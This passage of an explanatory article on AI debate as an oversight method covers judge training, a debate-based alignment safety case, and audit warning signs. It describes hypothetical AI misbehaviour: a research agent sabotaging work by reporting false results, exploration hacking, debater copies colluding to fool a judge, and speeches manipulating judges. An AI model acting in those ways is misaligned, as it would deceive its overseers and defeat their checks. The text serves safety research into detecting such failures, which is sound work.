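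Debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge trained on the squares that the agents chose. On handwritten digits, consultancy and the better forms of debate both reached about 94%. Debate had apparently been protecting the judge from errors that it no longer made after this training. This supports training the judge as well, but the judge here was a classifier that learned from true labels, which are missing from the tasks where debate would be most useful. It also read no arguments, so a judge of written debates might benefit from an opponent in ways this one could not.

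### What the safety case still needs

Even a judge that stays accurate throughout training would not show that a model is safe to use. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the rest of the argument in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. A developer would have to defend four claims:

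1. Training has reached a point where neither debater could do much better by changing strategy.
2. At that point, the model gives wrong answers in no more than a small, known share of cases.
3. The share stays small while the model is in use, because training continues.
4. The setting is one where that many errors cannot cause a disaster.

The Google DeepMind results are mainly relevant to the first claim. The team matched generators and critics from slightly different stages of training and found no consistent improvement in either after about 40% of the run. Training had apparently settled, but possibly on strategies that a better player could beat. A model might also avoid trying a strategy so that training never rewards it, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues want guarantees against this and say nobody yet knows how to get robust ones. Brown, Kirch and colleagues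 (2026) found initial evidence that exploration hacking may be a more serious problem in debate than in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The second claim requires a protocol that obfuscated arguments cannot defeat, and human judgments without large systematic errors. The Google DeepMind experiments used one critique, at most one rebuttal and an AI judge, so they tested neither requirement. A protocol with good incentives in theory may not be enough. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on the prover-estimator protocol and report misaligned incentives, even though the rewards closely matched the theory.

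The fourth claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage requires. If an agent takes 200 actions and 1% are bad, about two will be bad. Sabotage that needs ten is then very unlikely to succeed, unless the bad actions cluster. Buhl and colleagues would therefore run the agent in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time, have a trained checker debate its final paper repeatedly, and reset everything afterwards. They do not expect this to cover the most dangerous systems, for which a few errors could be enough.

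Both debaters must also be trying to win. When the Google DeepMind team instructed the generator to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak. The team calls this a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive might not stop so easily. Two copies of such a model could also collude to fool the judge. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that their argument was "not strong with current techniques", and the later training results strengthen only part of it.

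### Warning signs during training

The clearest warning sign is reward rising while audited accuracy falls. To detect this, an organiser needs either problems with trustworthy answers that are kept out of training or experts who check a random sample of the model's work. Detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70% takes about 1,250 answers at each of two checks, with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection. Detecting a fall to 65% takes about 330 per check. Using the same problems at both checks usually reduces these numbers.

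The audit should also count the judge's false positives and false negatives separately. Judges in Wang's runs came to accept too many wrong answers, while judges in Wells and colleagues' runs came to reject too many correct ones. The approval rate alone can't distinguish either problem from a real change in answer quality.

One role winning almost every debate is another warning sign, and it can be detected without knowing the correct answers. It suggests that the judge is responding to the role instead of the evidence, and it means the verdicts provide little training signal. A balanced win rate doesn't rule out a problem, because both sides may be getting better at manipulation together. Playing current debaters against earlier versions helps show which side is changing, and reading a sample of transcripts helps show how.

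In Google DeepMind's unrestricted runs, speeches got longer before the collapse. With a word limit, an organiser has to look for other signs, such as bold text, capital letters, invented quotations or speeches that tell the judge how to rule. It is also worth tracking whether the judge's explanations get shorter. None of these signs would have caught the sum that came to 31. In the one pairing where Wang compared lengths, the wrong answers that fooled the judge were about as long as the others, at 186 tokens against 183.

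If these signs appear, the organiser should go back to the last version of the model that passed an audit and change the rules before continuing, for example by shortening critiques or adding a rebuttal. Adding the audit score to the reward would be a mistake, because training would then reward the model for exploiting the audit's weaknesses too.
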